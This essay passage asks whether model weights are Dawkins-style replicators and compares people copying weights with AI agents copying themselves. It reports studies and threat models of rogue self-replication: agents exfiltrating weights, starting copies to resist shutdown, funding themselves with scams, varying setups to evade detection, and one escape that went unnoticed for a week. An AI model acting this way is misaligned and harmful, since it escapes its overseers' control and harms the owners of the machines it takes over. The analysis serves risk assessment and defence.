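Biologists and philosophers have had a similar debate about genes. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), the biologist Richard Dawkins defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made", which leaves open who or what makes them. Genes multiply only with the help of a cell's molecular machinery, and no biologist has ever believed otherwise. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) explains that some critics took Dawkins to mean that a strand of DNA on a glass slide might start copying itself.

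A virus depends on others even more, since it uses the machinery of the cells it infects. Godfrey-Smith (2000), in *The Replicator in Retrospect*, points out that parasites become possible wherever such machinery exists, and that viruses can skip the growth most organisms need to reproduce. Viruses spread very well even though they can't copy themselves unaided. Model weights also rely on outside help to be copied, from computers, networks and people with a reason to download them.

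According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), Dawkins called a replicator active if it influences its own probability of being copied and passive if it does not. A gene that affects the body is active, while DNA that the cell never transcribes is passive. Dawkins also considered a photocopied page, which might count as active because people choose pages to copy for what is written on them.

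By this standard, a useful model's weights are active. The numbers in the file determine how well the model writes or programs, which affects how many people download it. Nobody would mirror a file of random numbers of the same size. Altering the weights can also change how many people copy them, as when somebody removes a model's refusals and thousands of people then want the result.

The same classification separates "germ-line" replicators, which could have an endless line of descendants, from "dead-end" ones, which could not. A replicator needs only the potential to count as germ-line, so a gene in a sperm cell that never fertilises an egg qualifies, and so does a model on a forgotten drive, because somebody could still copy it. Encrypted weights that only one chip could unlock would be closer to a dead end.

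One reply is that a file has no aims and stops spreading when people lose interest in it. In *Viruses of the Mind*, Dawkins (1991) agreed that bytes on a disk don't literally "want" anyone to copy them. He also distinguished computer viruses, which contain instructions to copy themselves, from useful programs, which spread because people evaluate them and recommend them to others. Published weights are like useful programs in that their spread depends on people's judgement, which can change.

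Godfrey-Smith also cautions that if a replicator is simply anything that some process copies, human thumbs qualify, since each generation has thumbs like the last. Calling weights a replicator therefore shows only that they can multiply without copying themselves, not that they will keep multiplying.

The reply is right about the future spread of a model, but that does little to help a recall. People who lose interest stop making new copies long before they have deleted all the old ones, and those copies still work. Because the model depends on people to spread, authorities can limit its spread by reducing the number of people willing to copy it, much as vaccination ended smallpox by leaving the virus too few people to infect. A better free model can have a similar effect by removing people's reasons to copy the old one. It would not stop a running agent that copied itself, which could continue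 after every human had lost interest.

### People and agents compared

The table compares ordinary copying by people with an agent that copies its own weights to new machines and runs them there.

| | People copying weights | An agent copying itself |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Each holder separately | The model, though a person may have started it |
| What each copy needs | A source for the file and enough disk space | Access to the weights, a machine with suitable processors, and the skill to set it up |
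| Stored or running | Usually stored until somebody wants to use it | Running, if it is to make further copies |
| Response to law | Penalties deter many people | Penalties work only on the people around it |
| Response to cost | People stop sharing or delete the file | It has to earn money, take over machines or stop |
| Concealment | A disconnected drive gives no sign of the file | Traffic, processor use and payments leave traces |
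| Adaptation | People retrain, compress and merge models | It can change its methods from one machine to the next |
| Where others can intervene | Before release, then mainly at hosts and cloud companies | At the developer's servers, then at vulnerable machines, cloud accounts and payments |

Copying weights is much easier for people than for an AI system because a person's copy needs less. A person with a spare drive doesn't need to know anything about AI and can skip two of the skills that AISI tests, obtaining resources and keeping a copy running.

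The two kinds of copying also produce variety in different ways. Dawkins held that no copying process is perfect, so a population of replicators comes to include different varieties (quoted in Quotables' *selfish gene summary*, 2018). Model files are close to an exception, because a hash can reveal an error in a download. They vary because people alter them on purpose. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, using "family trees" to trace how traits pass between models and change. Models in the same family resembled one another significantly.

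An agent can adapt without changing its weights, for example by reading the error message when one way of breaking into a machine fails and then trying another. Dawkins wrote in 1991 that computer viruses did not yet evolve by natural selection, because programmers had to invent each new trick. An agent can invent some tricks itself, which makes it harder to stop than an ordinary virus even if every copy is identical.

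### Deterring people and removing agents

Law can discourage people from copying models because most people have something to lose. A company that shares a leaked model risks a lawsuit, and a hobbyist who is only curious may decide the file isn't worth the trouble. Cost can also discourage people, as download charges might have discouraged Presser. These pressures can greatly reduce further copying, but they don't retrieve copies that already exist.

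Courts cannot jail or fine an agent, so somebody has to remove it from every machine. The agent may also resist removal, for instance by starting a copy elsewhere before a shutdown that would keep it from finishing its task. It is uncertain how often current models would do this unprompted.

Defenders could look for the network traffic and processor use that copying produces, but these signs may not be enough, according to Air and colleagues. The agents in their trials moved weights with three different tools and set up each copy with different folders, startup scripts and settings. A defender could not have caught every copy by searching for one fixed pattern.

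METR's 2024 analysis of rogue replication, which Longterm Wiki summarises, found no decisive barrier to AI agents multiplying to the point where they could do the work of thousands or millions of people. METR had expected money to be a problem, but then estimated that agents with 5% of the market for business email scams, in which criminals trick companies into sending payments, would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. With that money, the agents could buy processors from ordinary shops or rent them through shell companies. METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to locate and shut down hidden clusters run by agents with expert computer security skills.

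This is a judgement about what capable agents could do in principle, and METR's researchers disagreed about how likely it was. Some doubted that minimally capable agents would ever control a dangerous amount of hardware, meaning the equivalent of more than 10,000 Nvidia H100 processors. A growing operation also needs more customers or victims, more suppliers and more places to put its machines, and each gives investigators another chance to notice it.

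Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, believes the world is rapidly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports this alongside the objection that Palisade's test environments were like "soft jelly", which is a fair description of the tests. For Ladish's prediction to come true, a leading model would also have to get its own weights out and take over thousands of suitable machines, and the tests included neither step. On the need for machines, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence told Live Science that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself at present because of the resources it would need.

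Agents may also refuse to copy themselves. At the third step of Palisade's chain trials, copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 327 of 421 attempts. Copying the weights also copies any training to refuse, so such training could slow every generation of copies, which no law can do directly. But it is unreliable, since none of the 114 attempts at the second step ended in a refusal and anyone who has the weights can train refusals away.

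### How fast the copies could multiply

In Palisade's longest chain, each new copy took about 50 minutes. If every copy made another in that time, the number would double every 50 minutes. Starting from one, it would pass eight million after 23 doublings, or 19 hours and 10 minutes:

2^23 = 8,388,608

This assumes that every attempt succeeds. If each attempt takes 50 minutes and succeeds with probability p, the expected number of copies after n rounds is

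(1 + p)^n

The result depends enormously on p, as the same 23 rounds show for several of Palisade's success rates:

| Chance of success per attempt | Expected copies after about 19 hours |
|---|---|
| 100% | 8.4 million |
| 81% (Claude Opus 4.6 installing a Qwen model) | 840,000 |
| 33% (Qwen3.6-27B) | 700 |
| 6% (Qwen3.5-122B-A10B at the third step) | 4 |

Palisade's public simulator makes a similar calculation. The Decoder reports that Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours in the simulator, which is close to what the formula gives for an 81% success rate and a round every 45 minutes. Palisade describes this as an upper limit because the simulator supplies unlimited targets. The figure is also doubtful because Opus was installing a Qwen model in the experiment, so its copies would have had Qwen's much lower success rate. To sustain 81%, the agents would need access to the weights of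 a model as skilled as Opus.

Hardware is an even tighter limit. At one or two dollars an hour for each copy's processor, 8.4 million copies of Qwen3.6-27B would cost $8 million to $17 million an hour to run. An agent that hijacks machines avoids that cost, but it can only use machines that someone else is already paying for. If only 10,000 vulnerable machines had suitable processors, copies that doubled without any failures would fill them all in about 11 hours. A faster agent would reach that limit sooner but wouldn't get any more machines.

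The number of copies might not grow. Suppose an agent lasts ten days on a machine before the owner removes it, and takes over a third of the suitable machines it finds. It has to find more than three in those ten days to leave more than one successor on average. If each agent finds only two, the agents will eventually die out. Setting up a copy in 50 minutes therefore doesn't guarantee rapid growth, because finding the next machine could take weeks.

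The Internet Worm of November 1988 shows how quickly a program can spread when suitable machines are plentiful. Dawkins describes how this small program, which its author had not meant to do much damage, clogged about 6,000 computers within 24 hours. It could run on ordinary machines of the time, without a special processor. Administrators cleared it within days by disconnecting computers and fixing the flaws it used. The worm stopped running long ago, but people have kept its code, including on a floppy disk at the Computer History Museum in California.

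Dawkins also noted that a virus that copies itself too fast is soon noticed, because it slows down its victims' computers. An agent would face the same tradeoff: if it spread slowly, it could stay hidden for longer, but it would lose most of the advantage that the doubling calculation seems to give it.

People already copy models very fast. Qwen3.8-27B had 7.3 million downloads within two months of its release. Nobody had to break into a computer, and Hugging Face served the downloads as ordinary traffic. Many were probably automated, but if only one in a hundred created a lasting holder, the model would have 73,000 holders, about a hundred times the number of copies in the table's Qwen3.6-27B row. At the success rates open models have shown so far, an agent would add little to the spread of a model that people want.

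### Which mistakes a developer can still correct

A developer that publishes weights may discover that it made a mistake. As long as people do the copying, others can often limit the damage without a recall by switching to a better version, fixing the flaws that attackers use, or removing the file from hosts. The developer can also test its next model more carefully. There may be time for all of this because a stored file does nothing until somebody uses it.

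A mistake about whether a model would copy itself is harder to correct. A better version would not help, because the developer can't install it on machines it doesn't control, and an agent trying to keep running would have no reason to replace itself with a model trained to stop. Air and colleagues write that once an agent has left its original machines and begun to replicate, "there is no single off switch". Each owner has to clean up their own machine, and a copy that one owner misses can reinfect the other machines.

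Fixing software flaws would be more useful against such agents than it is against human attackers with a stored model. A fix protects the machine's owner and also removes a place where the next copy could run. If enough owners install it, the number of running agents will fall even if nobody has found them all. The weights would probably survive on somebody's drive, so a person could restart the agents, but the agents would then face better defences.

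A developer has only one chance to keep a model's weights private. After LLaMA leaked, Meta lost its chance to stop the copying within hours. There are usually many chances to limit the harm, though, and a mistake about a model as weak as GPT-2 does very little. Having only one chance to keep the weights private matters most when a model could do great damage before anyone has time to respond, or when the necessary defence would take years to build.

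Each developer also gets its own single try with every model. If 50 releases each had a 1% chance of a disastrous mistake, independently of one another, the chance of at least one disaster would be

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%

Developers can lower that figure by learning from one another's smaller mistakes, if somebody notices them and publishes what went wrong. They can also release models in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3.

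With self-exfiltration, a developer could make an irreversible mistake before anyone has decided to release the model. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to publish. If agents in a similar test took their model's weights, the decision that allowed it would have been an engineer's choice of which machines they could reach. The people who normally approve releases might not have known about that choice.

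A single escaped copy would at first be much easier to eliminate than a popular open model. Nobody else would have a copy to replace it, and it would need a large machine that somebody could switch off. But the developer would have to find it before it made more copies or a person saved the file, and OpenAI's agents went unnoticed for more than a week. Keeping the weights on machines that agents cannot reach, and limiting how much data can leave those machines, would give a developer more than one chance to stop an escape, because the weights would still be in place after each failed attempt.
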